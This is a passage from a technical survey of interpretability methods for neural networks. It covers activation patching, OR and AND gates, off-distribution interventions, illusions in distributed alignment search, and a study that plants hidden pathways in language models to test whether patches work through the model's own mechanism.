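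They also show that "smallest" can mean several things. In one example, six components output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or (true when exactly one of its inputs is true). The network combines all six outputs with ⊕, which cancels everything except x₂. A circuit made of the first three components also outputs x₂, and removing any one of them breaks it for some input. Removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single component that works, but a search that removes components one at a time would stop at three.

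The hitting-set result can also fail for patching when some components oppose the output. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently lower a model's performance, so that noising them improves it. Suppose the toy unit's clean state is (1, 1, 0.4) and the other run is (0, 0, 0). The clean sum is 1.2, so the unit fires. In the corrupted run, restoring h₁ alone or h₂ alone makes it fire, which looks like an OR circuit. But in the clean run, removing either h₁ or h₂ lowers the sum to 0.2 and stops the unit from firing, which looks like an AND circuit. Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish features like h₃, which are present and oppose the output, from pertinent negatives, which support the prediction by being absent.

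### Testing the gates in a language model

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between noising and denoising to sort a model's connections. In addition to AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute a separate amount. Noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. They therefore label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

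Chen and colleagues tested these labels in GPT-2 small on the task with "John" and "Mary", by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is weak evidence, because they had selected those connections partly for having little effect when noised. The AND result is more informative. The labels also depend on the cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so they keep the two circuits about equal in size.

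The inputs to OR gates almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates provide backups.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, and OR gates make their results partly arbitrary. Suppose A and B feed an OR gate, and a method tests A first. Corrupting A has no effect because B still works, so the method discards A and leaves it corrupted. When it then corrupts B, the output breaks, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. One such method was run with different random seeds to find circuits of 5,000 connections. On average, two runs differed by about 510 more connections when the method used noising alone than when it used both noising and denoising.

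The circuits found using both directions were also more complete, because removing them damaged task performance more. But they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the circuits found by noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

### When two causes would each be enough

OR circuits raise an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis made precise, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so its breaking seems to depend on neither. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability methods that change one component at a time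 will systematically miss such *overdetermined* causes.

The problem can also arise when components aren't exact copies. Mueller describes a component that predicts country names and receives input from a detector of geographical terms and a detector of political terms. If either detector drives the component close to its maximum, removing the other has little effect. The two detectors may seem interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but testing more varied inputs could distinguish them.

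He distinguishes this from *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. Some attention heads in language models are backups like Billy's rock, becoming active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these backups are usually imperfect. In one study they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the main head still appeared to have about 30% of its real importance. The backup shows no effect until the main head is disabled.

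Mueller endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, and extends it to cases without a matched pair. He recommends removing a component where it is active and also setting it to a high value where it is inactive. The second intervention tests for pertinent negatives, since it adds something absent to see whether the output changes. In the toy unit, it would reveal h₃ without a source run that contains it. However, the researcher has to choose the high value, which loses the main advantage of copying values from real runs.

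It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several similar components usually add up, so each one's effect remains visible. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found are some evidence that it occurs in a small model, but connections with small separate effects could also fall below the cut-off and be labelled OR.

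Counterfactual search handles overdetermination better in one respect, because it can change several features at once. If it can only lower h₁ and h₂ from the toy unit's original clean state, it has to change both, since setting either one to 0 leaves a sum of 1. But a pertinent positive hides the redundancy completely, because it needs only one of the two features and the search prefers small sets, so it leaves out the other.

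### What counts as absent

Calling a feature absent requires a value that represents its absence. Artelt and Hammer make this value explicit by subtracting a baseline b from each feature, so that a feature is "off" when it equals b. They suggest the feature's average as one possible baseline. The choice can change the explanation considerably. For example, switching off an income of £30,000 lowers it to zero if the baseline is zero, but raises it to £35,000 if the baseline is an average of £35,000.

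If the classifier gives the baseline input the same class as the original, the smallest pertinent positive is empty, because the prediction stays the same with every feature off. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative, or requiring that some features keep their values. Denoising has a similar problem when the corrupted run already produces the clean answer, since there is nothing to restore.

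Activations rarely have an obvious baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda see "no special meaning" in an activation of zero, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, find no consensus on what should replace a removed component. In the earlier example, a unit has the value 11 for singular subjects and 9 for plural ones, and neither value indicates that a feature is absent. If we choose 9 as the baseline, we treat singular as the feature that can be present or absent, and if we choose 11, we treat plural that way.

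Mueller allows an exception for units whose normal value is zero. The main examples are the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. For these features, "absent" has a reasonably clear meaning, so one could search for pertinent positives and negatives among them much as CEM does among pixels.

For other activations, the distinction can depend on how the network stores its information. If we replace h₃ in the toy unit with k = 1 − h₃ and change the rule to h₁ + h₂ + 2k ≥ 3, the unit fires in exactly the same cases as before, but the clean state becomes (1, 1, 1). With zero as the baseline, h₃ was an absent feature that would stop the unit from firing if added, whereas k is a present feature that belongs in every pertinent positive.

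Patching gives the same results for both versions, because it compares two runs and doesn't depend on which value means "absent". With (0, 0, 1) as the original source, k is 0 in the source run, and copying that value into the clean run stops the unit, just as copying h₃ did.

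## Whether a changed activation must stay within the natural distribution

People who favour latent-space counterfactuals want a changed input to look like real data. One can make the same demand of activation patching, which mixes values from two real runs. Suppose two hidden units always have equal values because both encode the same fact about the input. If their values are (2, 2) in the source run and (5, 5) in the target run, copying the first unit's value into the target run gives (2, 5), a state the network never reaches by itself.

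### When swapping coordinates leaves the natural region

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem arises for most shapes of activation manifold. In their simplest case, the natural activations of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The source activation is c + u and the target activation is c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target lands at c + (u₁, v₂). Its squared distance from the centre is

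u₁² + v₂²

and the patch leaves the disc whenever this exceeds r². The worst case is u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). The patched point is then √2 times r from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural activation.

If both points come uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it. But if the natural activations lie on a line, as with the two equal units, every patch between two different points lands off the line.

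Grant and colleagues also work out which shapes a patch can never leave. Suppose that swapping any coordinates between any two members of a set always gives another member. Then the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. To see why, choose any such combination, and for each coordinate pick a member of the set that has the desired value there. Start with the first member, copy in the second coordinate from the second member, then the third coordinate from the third member, and so on. Each step stays in the set by assumption, so the chosen combination is in the set too. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. (Without convexity there are other exceptions, such as the four corners of a square.)

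So patching is certain to stay in the natural region only if the patched coordinates can vary independently of the rest. The same holds for DAS in its rotated coordinates. The theorem doesn't cover how often a patch leaves the region in practice, or how far.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from natural ones in language models based on Meta's Llama. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations, like the shift that Singh and colleagues derived. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and the third is Boundless DAS. They used the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one collection must move to turn it into another. In all three cases, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than one set of natural activations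 was from another.

Only Boundless DAS copies values from a source run, so the direct evidence about patching comes from a single model and task. Grant and colleagues point out that these departures from the natural distribution don't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

### Departures that later layers ignore

If the next layer computes h₁ + h₂, adding (1, −1) to the activation doesn't change the result, even if no natural activation has the resulting values. Adding a change v to an activation h doesn't affect the output of a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. These changes form the *null space* of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function of the activation, such as all the remaining layers together. They call a departure from the natural distribution *harmless* if it lies in this wider null space and the claim is only about what the function computes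 overall.

Some departures from the natural distribution are harmless because the later layers use only part of the information in a unit. Suppose they use the sign of unit b but not its size. For inputs with small numbers, units a and b are 1 and 2, and for inputs with large numbers they are 6 and 9. Copying b from a small-number run into a large-number run gives (6, 2), which never occurs naturally. But b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

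A departure from the natural distribution that is harmless for one claim can still undermine another. When we added (1, −1), the sum stayed the same but each unit's contribution changed, so anyone explaining what h₁ contributes by itself would get the wrong answer.

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical test that fits a flat surface through the natural activations closest to the patched one and takes v to be the part of the patched activation that lies outside this surface. The test then adds v to many other activations and checks that the output hardly changes. They warn that this is only an approximation.

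### Departures that switch on a silent unit

*Hidden pathways* are a more serious problem. These are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

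ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network sums the three units to get a score and predicts class A if the score is positive. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the shift from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
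| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after the shift | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift changes both predictions to A, but both shifted activations are unnatural. In the first case, the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues say that the shift crosses the decision boundary only by activating this hidden pathway, but that is true only of the first case. In the second case, the shift crosses the boundary through unit 1, which one of the natural class A activations also uses. The second shifted activation is unnatural because class A activations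 never have h₄ = 0.5, and without that value unit 1 would be zero.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the shifted activations onto the *convex hull* of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural activations. Here the hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and both shifted activations project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At that point unit 3 is inactive and the score is 0, so the network no longer predicts A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the manifold.

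This check is weaker than it looks, because the network doesn't classify the midpoint as A even though it is the average of the two class A activations. The midpoint is the only point on the segment with a score of zero (at (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), for example, the score is 0.05). If we moved the shifted activations to either of the natural class A activations, which are equally close, the network would predict A. So the projection removed the hidden pathway, but it also happened to land on the one point in the hull that the network doesn't classify as A.

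The convex hull of natural activations can also include points off their manifold, because it fills in the space between the activations, where the network may never produce anything. If the natural activations formed a circle, for example, the hull would include the whole interior.

The shift in this example isn't a value copied from another run, but copied values can cause the same trouble. In another of their examples, the output depends on the sign of

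h₁ − h₂ + ½(h₃ + h₄)

On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. The target activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If we copy only h₂ from the source, the target becomes (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1. This matches the source output, so a researcher might conclude that the decision normally depends on h₂. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

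A patch can also cause what they call *dormant behavioural changes*, which are effects that appear only in other contexts. They extend the ReLU example with a third class, C, and a number m that comes from the rest of the context. The score for A is now unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 + m − 1. Ties between A and B go to A. For the first shifted activation, the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and m − 0.5 for C. If m is 0.5, the network predicts A as intended, but if m is 0.9, it predicts C. For natural activations, unit 3 is zero, so the network can't predict C unless m exceeds 1.25.

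A researcher who tested only contexts with small m would miss this. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it departs from the natural distribution.

### Training the patch to stay close

They also propose an addition to DAS that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In the earlier example with four shapes, copying Y₂ should put the network in a state where both pairs match. Many natural inputs produce such a state, and the average of their activations can serve as a target. Grant and colleagues call this average a *counterfactual latent* vector, h_CL. If ĥ is the patched activation, the counterfactual latent loss is

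L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is ε · L_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is the usual loss and ε sets the weight of the new one. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

A modified version applies the loss only to the subspaces that represent the hypothesised variables, and omits L_DAS. The test used a simulated hidden layer with ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid. The two grid coordinates were noisy, and the layer had 16 further coordinates of pure noise. A small network was then trained to recognise the classes. Ordinary DAS training gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two grid coordinates and an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.997. The modified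 loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 0.9988.

The smaller distance is unsurprising because the new loss minimises a very similar quantity. Both accuracies were close to 1, which shows only that the constraint did no damage. In a more informative transfer test, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment on four widely spaced classes and tested it on four closely spaced ones, and vice versa. The new loss gave higher accuracy on the held-out classes. Across 30 training runs, distance explained 73% of the variation in this accuracy, which fell by about 3.4 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in distance. However, the runs used three different combinations of losses, so some of this correlation may come from other differences between them.

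The loss has the same weakness as the hull projection because its target is an average. If the only variable in the ReLU example were the class, the target for class A would be the midpoint with a score of zero. Grant and colleagues concede that a small distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They also say that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, that the loss reduces both, and that they have tried the modified version only in simple synthetic settings.

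### Following the manifold or returning to it

One can also model the manifold itself instead of pulling activations towards an average. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each of the seven answers and found that these averages formed a ring in weekday order. They fitted a smooth curve through the ring, then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

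Along the curve, the model's answer changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of this path, unrelated words together sometimes became more probable than any single answer. A similar difference appeared in a small video model trained to predict a car's movement. Halfway along a straight path, the predicted car was blurred, while the curved path moved it smoothly up a hill.

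Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by adding up how far the output probabilities strayed from the ones the model gives naturally. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the straight path's total was 2.8 times the curve's.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of output probabilities and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. This amounts to a counterfactual search in representation space, with a full set of probabilities as the target instead of a single label. For weekdays, the solutions matched the curved path with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. So an optimiser doesn't always end up far from natural activations, although it probably helped that this one searched only the 32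 directions in which those activations vary most.

Fitting the curve required knowing the order of the days in advance. In the language tasks, the answer was the concept itself, so the model's outputs revealed the geometry. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as refusal may be harder to handle, and that they haven't tested intermediate variables. Patching experiments often study intermediate variables, such as the carried 1 in addition.

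Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, don't need to know the order of anything. They trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. To correct an edited activation h, they first rescale it and mix it with an equal amount of random noise:

z = 0.5h + 0.5 · noise

The noise hides the unnatural details of the edit, and the diffusion model replaces them with natural ones as it removes the noise over 20 steps. More noise allows a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit.

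Luo and colleagues tested how much this process disturbs ordinary activations by putting the results back into the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. Applying the correction after adding steering vectors made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. The diffusion model is still imperfect. For the same Llama model, the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations was 5.9, compared with 2.6 between two samples of real ones.

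These experiments tested steering, and the method would miss some of the departures from the natural distribution that patching causes. The diffusion model processes each token's activation separately. If we copy the whole vector at "king" into the queen sentence, that vector is itself natural, so there is nothing to correct, but its combination with the vectors at other positions may be unnatural. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together in future work.

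Altmeyer and colleagues' objection to generators also applies to the correction. When a second model rewrites the activation, part of the effect on the output may come from the rewriting. One could control for this by also adding and removing noise in an unpatched run.

*reward-lens* has a simpler tool that flags unnatural patches without correcting them. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

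where μ is the average natural activation and Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The activation (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0. Swapping its second coordinate with that of (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which has a distance of about 4.5, even though 1 and −1 are ordinary values for each coordinate.

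The library labels a distant patch harmless if its effect on the output is small and pernicious if the effect is large. Effect size is a poor guide to whether a patch is harmful, because a patch with a small effect may cause a dormant change, and one with a large effect may be doing what a correct hypothesis predicts. The Mahalanobis distance is also lowest at the average activation, which therefore counts as the most natural point. If natural activations were spread evenly around the weekday ring, the ring's empty centre would have a distance of zero.

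### A task in which the model uses a straight line

Even if activations lie on a curve, the model may not use the curve in its computation. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers, using prompts that end with text such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". In layer 13, the activations for different numbers form a curve. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction, u, that controls the comparison.

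In one example, the clean prompt contains 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt contains 12 and 61. When only the component along u, at the position of the first number, was copied from the clean run into the corrupted run, the model answered 12. This is the expected result if u helps to determine *which* number is larger and the model gets the number itself from the corrupted prompt.

The patch gave the expected answer for 94% of 400 new examples. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. For three-digit numbers, the two directions were less similar (0.82), and the patches worked in 86% and 80% of cases. With only 16 training examples, DAS found a direction that worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so the experiments used 128.

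Hindupur and colleagues then traced how the model uses this information. An attention head copies the first number's value to the position of the second number, where the two values lie along separate, nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into an answer. Freezing 12 of these neurons made patches to the two directions much less effective. This makes it less likely that DAS merely found a shortcut, though they don't rule that out.

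In the example, the patched activation takes its coordinate along u from the activation for 99 and its coordinates in every other direction from the activation for 12. A mixture like this generally lies off the curve, but the model still compares the numbers as predicted. The departure seems harmless for a claim about what controls the comparison.

This is consistent with the weekday results, because Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered concepts, and weekdays form a cycle with no natural order along a straight line. But straight paths also worked badly for letters and ages, which are ordered. This may be because the tasks differ. Wurgaft and colleagues had the model name a particular letter or age, whereas a comparison only requires establishing which number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues also cite a study of a model that uses a curve to decide where to break a line of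 text. So finding a curve isn't enough to establish whether a given computation depends on it.

The comparison study covers one model and one operation. It shows that changing u is enough to change the answer, but the model might still be able to compare numbers without u.

### Why a test may need an unnatural state

Grant and colleagues stress that whether leaving the natural distribution does harm depends on the claim being tested. If someone claims that later layers ignore a certain direction, the obvious test is to change the activation along that direction and keep everything else fixed. If that direction normally varies together with others, the test has to create an unnatural activation, so a rule against leaving the natural distribution would prevent it.

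The same is true when two possible causes always occur together. In the example with two equal units, natural runs can't show which unit the later layers use, because the units always have the same value. The unnatural state (2, 5) can show this because the values differ. An experiment often has to break a natural correlation to find out which of two possible causes matters.

But the result then describes how the later layers respond to an unusual state, and it takes more evidence to show that the network works the same way on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues suggest, as one check, comparing which ReLU units are active in the patched run and in natural runs. In their example, this would show that unit 3 is active only after the shift. The first shifted activation is therefore good evidence that adding the shift can make the network predict A, but not that the network normally recognises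 class A in that way.

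## Whether searching for a change finds the mechanism or a shortcut

A search that only has to flip a model's output will usually find the change that flips it most easily, which may have little to do with how the model normally reaches its output. This risk applies to counterfactual searches over inputs and to distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses optimisation to choose the direction to patch.

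### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack and a counterfactual search can optimize the same objective, even though an attacker wants a change that nobody notices and an explanation needs one that people can see and understand. The objective of Wachter and colleagues does not capture this difference.

A linear classifier shows why unnoticeable changes are so easy to find. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each of a photograph's 150,528 values has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the score. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A bold stroke that changes 100 values by 1 adds at most 1. The faint speckle made by the small shifts is also closer to the original in squared distance (about 15, against 100 for the stroke), so the search tends to favor it.

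*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses this likeness by running the attack on a generator's latent code instead of on the pixels, with the same update as Dombrowski and colleagues. The method has no distance term, so the result tends to stay near the original only because the search starts there and stops at the first success. When a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified the image as a 6.

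They also measure what the search changed. For each labelled attribute a, such as glasses or lipstick, they train a predictor gₐ and compute

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / (range of a)

Adding these scores up over many images can expose a shortcut. If counterfactuals for a smile classifier regularly add lipstick, the classifier may be using lipstick as a sign of smiling. But the generator may also have changed both because they occur together in its training data, as with hair colour and gender in xGEMs. If the label flips while no score changes much, either the relevant attribute is missing from the list or the search has found an adversarial example that the generator can produce.

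An adversarial example at least shows how the model behaves, because the whole model runs on the changed input and produces the output. When a search edits a hidden activation, only the later layers run on the edited activation, so the search may find a shortcut that the model never uses on any natural input.

### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when one patches a single direction. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the target input. The first unit differs between the inputs but doesn't affect any later layer, so they call it *causally disconnected*. The second is 0 on both inputs but would change the output if its value changed, so they call it *dormant*.

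Patching along a direction v replaces only the target's component along v with the source's. If v has length 1 and points halfway between the two units, it is (1, 1)/√2. The source's activations minus the target's are (2, 0), and the component of this difference along v is √2. The patch therefore adds √2 · v, which is (1, 1), and the target becomes (0, 1).

| What one patches | New activation | Value that later layers read |
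|---|---|---|
| The first unit | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second unit | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last patch has an effect. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit turns this difference into a change in output. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model represents the difference along v, although nothing passes from the disconnected unit to the output in normal runs.

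An optimiser that searches for the largest effect will find v. If the direction makes an angle θ with the first unit, the patch changes the second unit by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Language models have room for many such directions in their MLP blocks, which expand a vector, apply a non-linear function and compress the result. In GPT-2 small, each block compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded vector have no effect on the block's output.

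Makelov and colleagues looked for this illusion in the task where GPT-2 small completes "John gave a book to" with "Mary". They trained DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, once in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on sentences with new names and templates. A fall of 100% in the table means the patch removed the model's preference for the correct name on average.

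| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP block: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without the part that the name mover heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
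| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the two-unit example. The effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP block produces no effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Even after the MLP block's weights were replaced with random numbers, the search found a direction with a stronger effect, so it is hard to see how such an effect could tell us what the block has learned.

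### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction that follows this variation will often have a disconnected part. They consider this a fact about how networks represent things, not a fault in the method.

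Their first argument concerns a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that returns its input, x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden activation to (3, 2, 1) and also gives an output of 5, even though h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input.

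Wu and colleagues apply the test for an illusion to h₃, the unit that carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer.

However, this figure depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, so that the patch replaces the whole component along it, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. They state in a footnote that rescaling would make the result look more illusory, but it makes it look less so. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which partly supports their wider point. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would swap the directions' roles.

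The objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure. Anyone who required a high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected this direction as an explanation. Wu and colleagues add that a fall in logit difference can mislead, because a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50%. But that example is extreme. GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in logit difference would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three like it would be enough to flip the answer.

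They also reported the illusion for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where a patch made the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A high accuracy on many examples may not be enough either, if the search has too much freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if one replaces the rotation in DAS with any invertible function, which they call an *alignment map*. They prove that some such map will perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under certain conditions. The main ones are that

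- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer;
- in every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the activation then identifies the input, so the map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After the exchange, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output.

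Sutter and colleagues showed that one can learn such maps in practice. They ran the task with two names on Pythia models, which are open language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With rotations, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

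The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore an important safeguard, but it would not have exposed the MLP direction of Makelov and colleagues, which also had its partial effect on new names.

Restricting the map to rotations is another safeguard, but it would miss any variable that a model encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no such variable was then known in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. With more flexible maps, the study found spurious routes in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues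 conclude that there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

### Planting a shortcut in a language model

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work for the right reason. So Liu and Chen (2026), in the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and checked which patches depended on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, mostly on two tasks. In one, the model has to produce "he" or "she" after sentences like the one about the king from Paris. In the other, it has to produce "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet".

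A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 3.0 and b is 3.2, the unit stays at zero on every prompt and the model behaves as before. A patch that pushes u · x to 4 activates it. Each configuration has 24 of these units, and there are four ways for them to affect the answer:

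- new units write directly to the output;
- the units drive one existing neuron;
- the units drive 64 existing neurons;
- the units drive 128 existing neurons, but each stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

For each successful patch, Liu and Chen switch off the planted units and check whether the answer flips back. If it does, the patch produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

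They first tested whether a patched activation's distance from natural ones can identify successes that use the wrong mechanism. They scored each distance measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface through nearby ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

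Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can flip the answer through a planted pathway, while flipping it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* uses, and from 0.23 to 0.87 for the practical test from Grant and colleagues. Staying near the natural distribution at the patched site is therefore poor evidence that a patch worked through the model's own mechanism.

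### Clamping the later units

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the patch.

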